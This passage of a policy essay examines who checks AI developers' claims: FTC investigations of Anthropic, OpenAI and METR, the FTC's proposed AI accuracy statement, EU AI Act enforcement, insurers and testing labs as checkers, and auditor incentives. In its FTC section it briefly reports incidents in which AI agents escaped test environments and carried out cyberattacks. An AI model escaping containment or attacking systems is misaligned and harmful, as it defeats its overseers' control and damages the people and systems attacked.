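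Investors had millions at stake and good reason to check how much of the app's work was automated, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the real figures, even within the company. Test purchases would not have revealed this, because a successful purchase looks the same whether software or a person completes it. Even a party with a large stake in a claim may need a subpoena to check it.

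### Warnings and inspections in Europe

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an inquiry into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek was not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false answers. The authority closed the case around the end of the year without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings, including in Italian.

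A warning does nearly the opposite of substantiation, because the seller tells users that it does not vouch for the answers and leaves the checking to them. This is more honest than saying nothing, but people often don't open the sources a chatbot offers, so many will probably read the warning and believe the answer anyway. The authority also accepted that no developer can yet eliminate false answers. It could reasonably ask for a warning, because requiring a chatbot that never errs would have amounted to a ban.

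In the EU too, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive allows national authorities and courts to require a trader to prove a factual claim, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate.

The European Commission's AI Office has broader powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on these companies since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those do not show whether a developer is complying, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's systems or to the source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines run up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

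These powers cover a developer's duties under the act, not every claim in its advertising, but the duties do cover several claims that matter to customers. Developers must give companies that build on their models accurate information about what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that has built a product on a model can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the rules. A large customer that finds a fault but can't see its cause, as happened with Claude Code, could in principle ask the AI Office to find it, provided the fault also points to a breach of the act.

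### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The announcement came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

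The FTC sent civil investigative demands to the two companies on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and records of privacy policies. Anyone with all of these could compare what a developer told customers about safety with what its staff had recorded. Customers and rivals could not demand these documents themselves, so the inquiry is unlikely to displace private checking.

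An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their link to possible consumer protection violations but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The description of the documents is less firmly supported because it first came from an unnamed person familiar with the demands.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency's spokesperson did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned them in a securities filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes that the demand appears to confirm this warning. The evidence is weak, because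 OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and the agency may have questioned its executives without saying so. But when an agency confirms only one company's name, it particularly harms that company if it is selling shares that day.

The FTC has not said publicly whether it suspects any particular statement by either company of being false, and it has not published a full list of the companies involved. An investigation does not mean that a company has broken the law, and many end without a complaint. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about, among other things, false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people. The public learned of it because the Washington Post obtained a copy, and no complaint appears to have followed. Documents that companies hand over in response to such demands are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so users may never learn what the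 FTC finds unless it files a case or publishes a report.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The agency may suspect METR of something, or it may only want evidence that METR collected about the developers. If it wants the evidence, it would be using a private checker's work much as it used the facial recognition tests. Even then, answering a long subpoena is expensive, and a small nonprofit will have more trouble paying lawyers than OpenAI will. Evaluators who expect such demands may become more cautious about what they write down.

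### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would extend its law against deception to the aims that developers build into their models. The FTC's earlier AI initiatives had mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what AI can do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

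The FTC starts from what developers have told the public. It quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC also relies on what users assume. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, quotes the FTC's view that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" when people make requests of AI systems. The FTC concludes that consumers reasonably expect a system to try to give the best answer it can. If a developer secretly trains the system to prioritize another goal, the difference between what the developer promised and what it sells may be deceptive. The FTC's example is a developer that makes its model "correct" what the developer sees as historical injustices in the facts.

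The FTC also cites a figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking of AI answers. Studies disagree about how often people skip this check, and this figure is at the high end. Whatever the exact number, when few customers check, a seller can break its promise for a long time before anyone notices.

The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits. Users would still have to catch these errors, which are the ones they meet most often. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could still break the law by misstating how often hallucinations occur. The FTC would therefore not act against Google for giving the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum, but it might act against a developer that falsely advertised a 1% error rate.

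A developer could avoid liability by disclosing its other aims. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

Much of the proposal is about state law. The FTC argues that a developer might secretly alter accurate outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems. The FTC says state law could not excuse this, and federal law would override a state rule that forced a company to deceive its customers. No court has tested that theory, according to PPC Land.

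Critics from several political directions object. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that every useful model is the product of choices about how it should answer, so a developer has no unaltered version to return to. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease from labelled examples, but say it becomes incoherent when applied to a language model as a whole. That goes a little too far, because Oumi measured the accuracy of Google's overviews on questions with settled answers. The objection is strong for questions without settled answers, such as the causes of a war or the fairness of a tax, because testers have no answer key for counting errors as they do with Workado's detector.

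The three groups also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They compare it to an agency requiring newspapers that promise the truth to change their editing or print a disclaimer. They add that a later commission could use the same power over what chatbots say about climate science or vaccines. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

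The FTC once took something close to the critics' view. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have required the agency to judge the content of the news. In the Techdirt essay *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller recalls that decision and complains that the new proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. He also describes Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but has a slogan promising to tell "the truth". Under the proposal, the slogan might cancel out the disclosure.

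The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Hospitals have good reason to agree, because when a test for bias leads to a repair, the model becomes more accurate for the patients on whom it had worked badly. A developer could instead change true answers to produce equal results, and the dispute is partly over which of these practices Colorado's law encourages.

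Others accept part of the FTC's case. Sayyed agrees that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the proposal is right to draw attention to the free speech problems of state laws but urges the FTC to use its own authority with restraint.

The FTC closed the comment period on its draft policy statement on AI accuracy on 31 July and had published no final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would create no new duty by itself, because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The draft may already be having some effect. The law firm note *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (Steptoe, 2026) recommends that companies compare their public statements about accuracy with what their models are designed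 to optimise. A company that follows this advice will check its own claims, but it has no reason to publish the results.

### Why regulators choose the cases they do

Unlike a plaintiff's lawyer, FTC staff do not gain financially from winning a case. Refunds go to customers and civil penalties go to the Treasury, so a large award adds nothing to the agency's budget. Congress gives the agency roughly $400 million a year for its work on mergers, monopolies and all kinds of consumer fraud. A thorough test of one model would use money that could fund cases about fake charities and subscription traps, and it costs more than proving that a figure in an advertisement is false.

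The agency's mandate also limits the penalties for false claims. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main method of recovering customers' money through the courts. This helps explain why most of the companies in the table paid nothing. In Varian's model, a party that must cover everyone's losses takes the right amount of care. A company that only has to withdraw a false claim keeps what it earned in the meantime, so its reasons to test the claim first are mostly fear of bad publicity and lawsuits.

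Politics has a more direct influence. The FTC has five commissioner seats, but only two commissioners, both Republicans, voted on the July proposal. President Trump had removed the two Democrats in March 2025. He had also ordered the proposal, in a December 2025 executive order that gave the agency 90 days to issue it, as Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The agency was almost four months late. In the FTC (2026) announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that a final policy would advance the president's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". Ferguson also co-chairs the president's task force on AI, so he has reasons to promote the industry as well as to police it, and companies in dispute with the White House may wonder which of these is motivating him.

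An election can lead the FTC to reverse an order, as it did with Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 a Democratic majority accused Rytr of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews and barred it from selling a review-writing service. Ferguson, then in the minority, dissented. In December 2025 the FTC, which he then led, set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

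The Rytr case, however, was about what customers might do with the product, not a false claim about how well it worked. Ferguson had voted to act against DoNotPay while Democrats controlled the FTC, and the agency brought the Workado case after he became chairman. Both parties have been willing to punish companies that advertise abilities they cannot demonstrate. They disagree more about what an AI system should be allowed to write.

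## Insurers and testing laboratories as paid checkers

An insurer has a reason to check AI claims for as long as it must pay for the losses they cause, whereas an election can change which claims a regulator investigates. Insurance can also provide a checker for a large group of users who lack one. Each policyholder pays a premium, and the insurer takes on thousands of risks that were too small for policyholders to investigate separately.

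Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI agent to handle orders, and each loses 500 dollars a year to its mistakes. A test costing 200,000 dollars would lead to repairs that prevent a tenth of those losses. Each company would gain only 50 dollars a year from the test, so none would pay for it. An insurer that covers half of the companies would save 250,000 dollars in the first year, which is more than the test costs. The insurer therefore turns what Olson calls a latent group into a privileged one, in which one member gains enough to pay for the whole test.

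With four insurers of equal size, each would save only 125,000 dollars, so none would run the test alone. They would have to share the cost, perhaps by setting up a laboratory together. Competition also limits how long an insurer keeps its gain, because rivals that learn the agent has become safer can offer cheaper cover without having paid for the test.

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. In the example, the test would not make up for the carelessness if it raised companies' losses by more than about 11%.

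### Lanterns, oil and sprinklers

In the 1830s Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, protected his factory against fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused. FM's *Our history* says he then recruited other careful mill owners to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The mutual, which grew into the company FM, covered only well-protected factories and returned any leftover premiums at the end of the term. Its members therefore kept the savings from preventing fires, whereas an ordinary insurer might have lost those savings to competition.

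Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, describes how one of these "factory mutuals" worked after he became its president in 1878. Until then its officers had inspected each mill about once a year, usually just before the policy expired. Atkinson introduced quarterly inspections, and the associated mutuals shared the cost. He also tabulated the causes of past fires and found that many had started with a broken lantern. His staff examined the lanterns in use and found no safe ones. They then spent five years working with a manufacturer to develop a cheap, safe lantern, and serious lantern fires in the insured mills stopped.

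Lubricating oil was another cause of fires. After a fire spread from loom to loom down a weaving room, Atkinson tested the oil and found that 24% of it evaporated in ten hours at the temperature of a hot bearing. He collected samples from other mills and concluded that only one mineral oil on the market was safe. When he told the other makers that he would warn all his members against their products, they threatened to sue. He urged them to go ahead, because a trial would publicise the facts. They changed their distillation methods instead, and a year later he could not find any of the dangerous oil even for an experiment. Mills outside the mutuals bought from the same market, so they also got safer oil, without paying for the testing.

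The mutuals also made automatic sprinklers a condition of cover, over the objections of some of Atkinson's colleagues. Fitting them throughout the insured mills took twenty years. Other insurers had no sprinkler standards of their own and met in Boston in 1895 to start writing them, according to AXA XL, an insurer descended from one of those companies.

Atkinson had an interest in making his company look good. The mutuals also refused or dropped badly protected factories, which would have lowered their losses even if the inspections had prevented nothing. It is harder to explain the end of lantern fires by this choice of factories, because even the best mills had been using unsafe lanterns.

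### Boilers, electrical goods and cars

American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days in the 1850s, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). Its founders, who set it up in 1866, thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspections, since the company would have to pay if its inspector missed a crack.

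Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance, reports that insurers spent about half of all premiums on inspection. From 1906 to 1915 inspectors found about 1.7 million defects, of which 184,240 were dangerous. Hartford published counts like these from its early years. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reprinted one of Hartford's monthly reports in 1869, when the company had 2,500 boilers under its care.

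These figures show that the inspectors found faults, but not how many explosions they prevented. Fitch notes that locomotive boilers, most of them uninsured, had a very bad record. But locomotives run under different conditions from factory boilers, and their explosions became less frequent after a federal agency took control of their design and inspection. Compulsory inspection could apparently prevent some explosions without insurance. Hartford later helped write the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which more than 100 countries now use, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014).

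Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894, when insurers paid an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to test materials for electric lighting, which was new and prone to causing fires. Manufacturers later paid to have their own products tested. The laboratory published lists of the products that passed, let manufacturers label them, and sent inspectors to factories to check that the goods still matched the tested sample. Its effect on fires is hard to isolate because wiring methods and building codes improved over the same decades.

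The best measurements come from car safety. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new models and publishes a rating for each. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, similar to a front corner hitting a tree. About 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023 nearly every car it tested earned a good rating.

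IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares small overlap ratings with police records of frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustment for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The records do not identify the kind of crash that the test imitates, so the benefit in those crashes is probably larger. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) found a 70% lower risk of death in left-side crashes.

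IIHS was evaluating its own tests, and carmakers that did well in them may also have improved their cars in ways the tests did not measure. Even so, a checker that can compare its ratings with road deaths has much better evidence than Atkinson had.

| Checker | Who paid | What it published | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory mutuals | Mill owners, through premiums | Standards and lists of reliable suppliers, free to members and applicants | Unsafe oils left the market and insured mills installed sprinklers |
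| Hartford Steam Boiler | Boiler owners, through premiums | Counts of defects | The company's standards fed into a national code |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | Lists of products that passed | Manufacturers had to meet its standards to use the label |
| IIHS | Car insurers | A rating for each model | Good ratings in the 2012 test rose from 10% to nearly all |

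### Why AI is harder to insure

A burnt mill, an exploded boiler and a crashed car all leave evidence and usually lead to an insurance claim. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law does not require companies to report many AI incidents, and that the victims may not know AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out. Self-driving car crashes are an exception, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to handle them fairly well.

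Even with perfect reporting, an insurer needs many claims to learn which precautions work. Suppose one policyholder in a hundred files an AI-related claim each year and a new safeguard would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the insurer would need to observe about 4,700 companies with the safeguard and 4,700 without it for a year. By the end of that year, most of them would probably be using a different model.

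Slow change helped the earlier checkers. Atkinson could spend five years on a lantern because mills would still need lanterns when he finished, and a crash rating stays valid as long as the manufacturer sells the same design. By contrast, Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 would have made a certificate issued in February out of date. But software repairs reach users much faster than safer cars reach drivers. HLDI, the data affiliate of IIHS, reports that cars with a good rating in IIHS's first frontal test, introduced in 1995, still made up only 64% of registered vehicles in 2018.

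The earlier checkers also gave buyers a signal they understood, such as a label on a lamp or a car's rating. Buyers who trusted it did not have to read the test report. No AI certificate is understood and trusted in this way yet.

### Exclusions, policies and AIUC-1

Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by refusing to cover AI risks, according to Tech Policy Press. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

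An insurer that excludes AI-related losses no longer has a stake in whether the AI works. The risk returns to the policyholders, who are again a latent group. Losing cover may lead a company to supervise its chatbot more closely, the reverse of moral hazard, but only if the company notices the new clause.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, with help from start-ups. An article published by the Institute for Law & AI names four of these start-ups: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the author's employer. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy, developed by Armilla, for companies sued over an AI tool's mistakes. Armilla assesses the tool first, and the policy pays only if the tool performs worse than expected. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify.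 This gives Armilla a reason to measure the initial error rate accurately, but not necessarily to reduce it, because the policy does not cover a chatbot whose error rate stays at 5%.

AIUC ties its insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1, which has more than 50 requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, reliability and data handling. The company announced itself in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an outside auditor collects evidence for the certificate each year, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter. The quarterly tests partly address the problem of changing products, but Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

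ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain insurance based on AIUC-1 certification. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. That is far more testing than most customers could do, but an agent that resisted all 5,000 could still fail up to 600 times in a million similar attacks. Certified companies can now display their certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) public registry of security assessments.

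### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers are better than governments at collecting some of the information needed to set safety standards, and could give people better incentives to meet them. A shorter version, published by the Cato Institute, adds that government regulators are not paid for performance. Insurers, however, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

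Schwarcz and Wolff reply that cyber insurance has had more than two decades to show this advantage and has largely failed. Insurers typically ask a company to complete a long security questionnaire, which often doesn't show how well the company has installed a safeguard. They then set the premium mostly by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may pay no less. Closer inspection might drive clients to a less demanding insurer. Insurers also struggle to learn from past attacks. The lawyers they supply after an incident sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because the records could help someone sue the client.

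Cyber insurance has a mixed record. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make a standard precaution of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best.

Companies took token precautions to satisfy insurers in Atkinson's day too. Makers of fire hose advised mill owners to hang up a cheap kind for the inspector, and much of it was worthless. The mutuals tested hoses themselves and told members which makers to trust. Hartford spent half its premiums on inspection. The failures of cyber insurance may therefore come less from insurance in general than from insurers that compete by asking few questions. AI insurers will face the same temptation, since a start-up selling the first policies of their kind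 needs customers.

Trout accepts that insurers often fail. He sees little need for them where a faulty product would drive customers away, because the seller already has a reason to fix it. He thinks they could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. A developer worth $10 billion that might cause $100 billion in damage can lose only what it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent damage beyond that. If it had to insure against the full amount, the premium would reflect the whole risk.

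Developers are unlikely to buy such cover voluntarily. Trout proposes a legal requirement to buy it, designed to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few leading developers. He would also bar each developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because then nobody else would have a reason to inspect it. (Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the paper.) In a mutual, each developer would help to pay for the others' disasters, so it would want them strictly inspected, as the mill owners did. Each developer would also have to let inspectors who partly answered to its competitors see its most valuable secrets.

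Schwarcz and Wolff count catastrophes among the risks that insurers handle worst. One faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, and insurers have no record of past AI disasters on which to base prices. Boiler insurers faced a milder version of this problem. An explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and Fitch thought predicting such events was as hopeless as predicting earthquakes. He proposed better inspection, which was reasonable because inspectors knew to look for corroded plates, faulty safety valves and cracks. Researchers have not yet agreed on a comparable list for AI. Until they do, an insurer could charge for covering a catastrophe without knowing how to prevent one.

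Insurers also care only about losses that someone can claim. California's 2025 law on advanced AI caps its penalties at $1 million, even for a major incident that kills more than 50 people. Victims may be able to sue under other laws, but if a developer would legally owe little for a disaster, its insurer has little reason to investigate the risk.

### When the tested company pays

A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents the audit covers. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict one may lose clients. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money when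 an agent with a lenient certificate failed. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to other insurers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the audited company no longer controls the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Despite these rules, factories paid about 480 dollars on average for an audit that should have cost around 800, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

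The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about 900 dollars from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
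- In the second year, they paid auditors between 700 and 1,050 dollars depending on how closely their results matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a factory to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

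| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the factory did not control its pay. Much of the difference therefore came from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular auditors.

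Pollution also fell at the factories with assigned auditors, mainly at the dirtiest ones. The size of that drop is less certain, because the estimate shrinks by nearly half when the analysis limits the influence of a few extreme readings. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say exactly how much each contributed. But auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

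### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have recently begun to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's. METR is the nonprofit that the FTC has included in its inquiry. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company likens the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

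METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still could not do this work without the access developers give it.

So far that dependence has not kept METR from contradicting Anthropic. In early November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

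OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. By the time a delayed report appears, OpenAI may have replaced the model. One assessor could redo a random part of another's work, similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. But each has agreed a particular scope with OpenAI, and if the scopes do not overlap, nobody will repeat anyone else's tests.

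The field is also small. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurance could reward careful AI companies, as it once rewarded safer building. According to the article's biographical notes, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. Together with Mann's investment, these ties connect a leading developer, its main outside evaluator and a company that certifies and insures AI products. They would make it harder to assemble a pool of auditors with no connection to the companies they examine, though they do not show that anyone has softened a finding.

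Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set. If each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

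The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Random assignment would offer less protection than it did among hundreds of factories in Gujarat, because with six clients and few qualified firms, an auditor could expect to get the same client again soon. A second team could still repeat the tests. But in Gujarat, accurate reports went to a state agency that had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. The White House commitments are voluntary, so a developer with a bad audit may have little to fear unless its customers, its insurer or a court acts on the result.

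## How much private checking reaches other users

An audit, a hospital's test or a customer's complaint helps other users of an AI model only if it changes the product they use, what they know about it, what they pay for it or what the seller may claim. Each of these changes requires someone other than the checker to act.

### Four routes to other users

A repair by the developer reaches the most people, because users benefit without having to know that anything was wrong. The checker has to report the fault, the developer has to reproduce and fix it, and users have to receive the new version. Reproducing a fault can be hard for a developer that doesn't have the customer's data or uses the product differently, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Some users may not receive the new version, and many Epic customers kept the old sepsis model for years. People who run downloaded models on their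 own machines can also keep a faulty version, since the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer may also repair only the example in the complaint. Google removed its overviews for two searches about liver tests, for example, which did not help patients who asked about kidneys.

When a finding is published, users can protect themselves without the developer's help, but only if they come across it, understand it and act on it while it is still true. A hospital manager who read Michigan's sepsis result could lower her expectations of the model the same day. Deciding how far to trust Google's overviews is harder, because studies differ in what they count as errors.

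A rating or a price can summarise a finding for people who will never read it. Car buyers, for example, use crash ratings without knowing how the tests work. For this to help AI users, someone has to turn the finding into a score, the score has to describe the product on sale, and buyers need another product they can choose instead. Meta's second-place score on LMArena did not describe the product on offer, because it was for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download. Prices are even less informative for users. A chatbot subscription usually costs the same whether the error rate is rising or falling, and when an insurer charges a company more for a risky AI agent, it tells only that company.

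A legal order protects all of a seller's customers, including those who never heard of the case, but it binds only that seller and often covers only one claim. The FTC's order against Workado did not make its detector more accurate or bind its competitors. Most private lawsuits settle before a judge orders anything.

Checkers also differ in whether they gain by telling anyone. A rival developer can win customers through a competitor's mistake only if those customers hear about it, so the rival publishes quickly. A plaintiff may get a larger settlement by agreeing to keep quiet. A large customer benefits from having the mistake fixed but gains very little from warning other users. An insurer that reveals which AI agents are safe helps other insurers win the safer clients.

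### How a finding stays private

Customers often find it easiest to deal with a fault by changing their own systems. A bank that catches its chatbot inventing interest rates can add an instruction to look up every rate, or a filter that blocks any rate missing from its price list. Either might take a few days, whereas persuading the developer to change the model might take months and fail. Once the bank has protected itself, it has less reason to press the developer for a repair, and the next bank runs into the same fault. The script that a Claude Code user wrote to make the model continue was a fix of this kind, and by itself it helped nobody else.

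A company that finds a problem in a model may not be free to publish it, because getting early access can require signing a confidentiality agreement that covers whatever the company learns. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI similarly accept redactions. The company can normally still tell the developer, so the problem can be fixed, but users depend entirely on the developer's willingness to act.

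Some sellers forbid customers to publish test results. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of databases in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle later barred customers from disclosing such results without its permission, and programmers still call this a DeWitt clause. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made security software, from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish tests or reviews. A clause can discourage publication even if no court would enforce it, because a tester has to risk a lawsuit to find out. A fairer term would let customers publish if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test, which would also protect the seller against careless testers. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses have used terms like this.

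Customers have reasons to keep their test questions secret. A law firm might need years to learn which contract clauses a model misreads, and a competitor could quickly copy a published list. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of the next model's training data. The firm could publish its error rates without the questions, but outsiders would have to take them on trust.

### The spillover fraction

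The spillover fraction, *s*, is the share of other people's possible gain from a check that they actually receive. It is 1 if every finding reaches everyone it could help and 0 if no finding reaches anyone but the checker. In the worked example, the other companies could gain 84,000 dollars from the testing that the customer with F = 0.3 buys.

| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing the customer buys | 9 | 9 |
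| Cost to the customer ($) | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Benefit to the customer ($) | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Benefit to everyone else ($) | 84,000 | 8,400 |
| Net gain to the whole group ($) | 102,000 | 26,400 |
| Days that would be best for the group | 100 | about 14 |

The customer's decision is the same in both columns because *s* does not appear in its condition, F × V + R > C. The customer's own gain is the same whether or not anyone else hears about the results.

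The last row of the table is easy to misread. The group's marginal benefit from testing is now (0.3 + 0.7*s*) × 20,000/√T. When *s* is 0.1, another day of testing does little for anyone but the customer, so the best amount drops to about 14 days, and nine days looks nearly adequate. An economist who took the secrecy for granted would see only that small shortfall in testing and miss the 75,600 dollars in benefits that secrecy keeps from the other companies.

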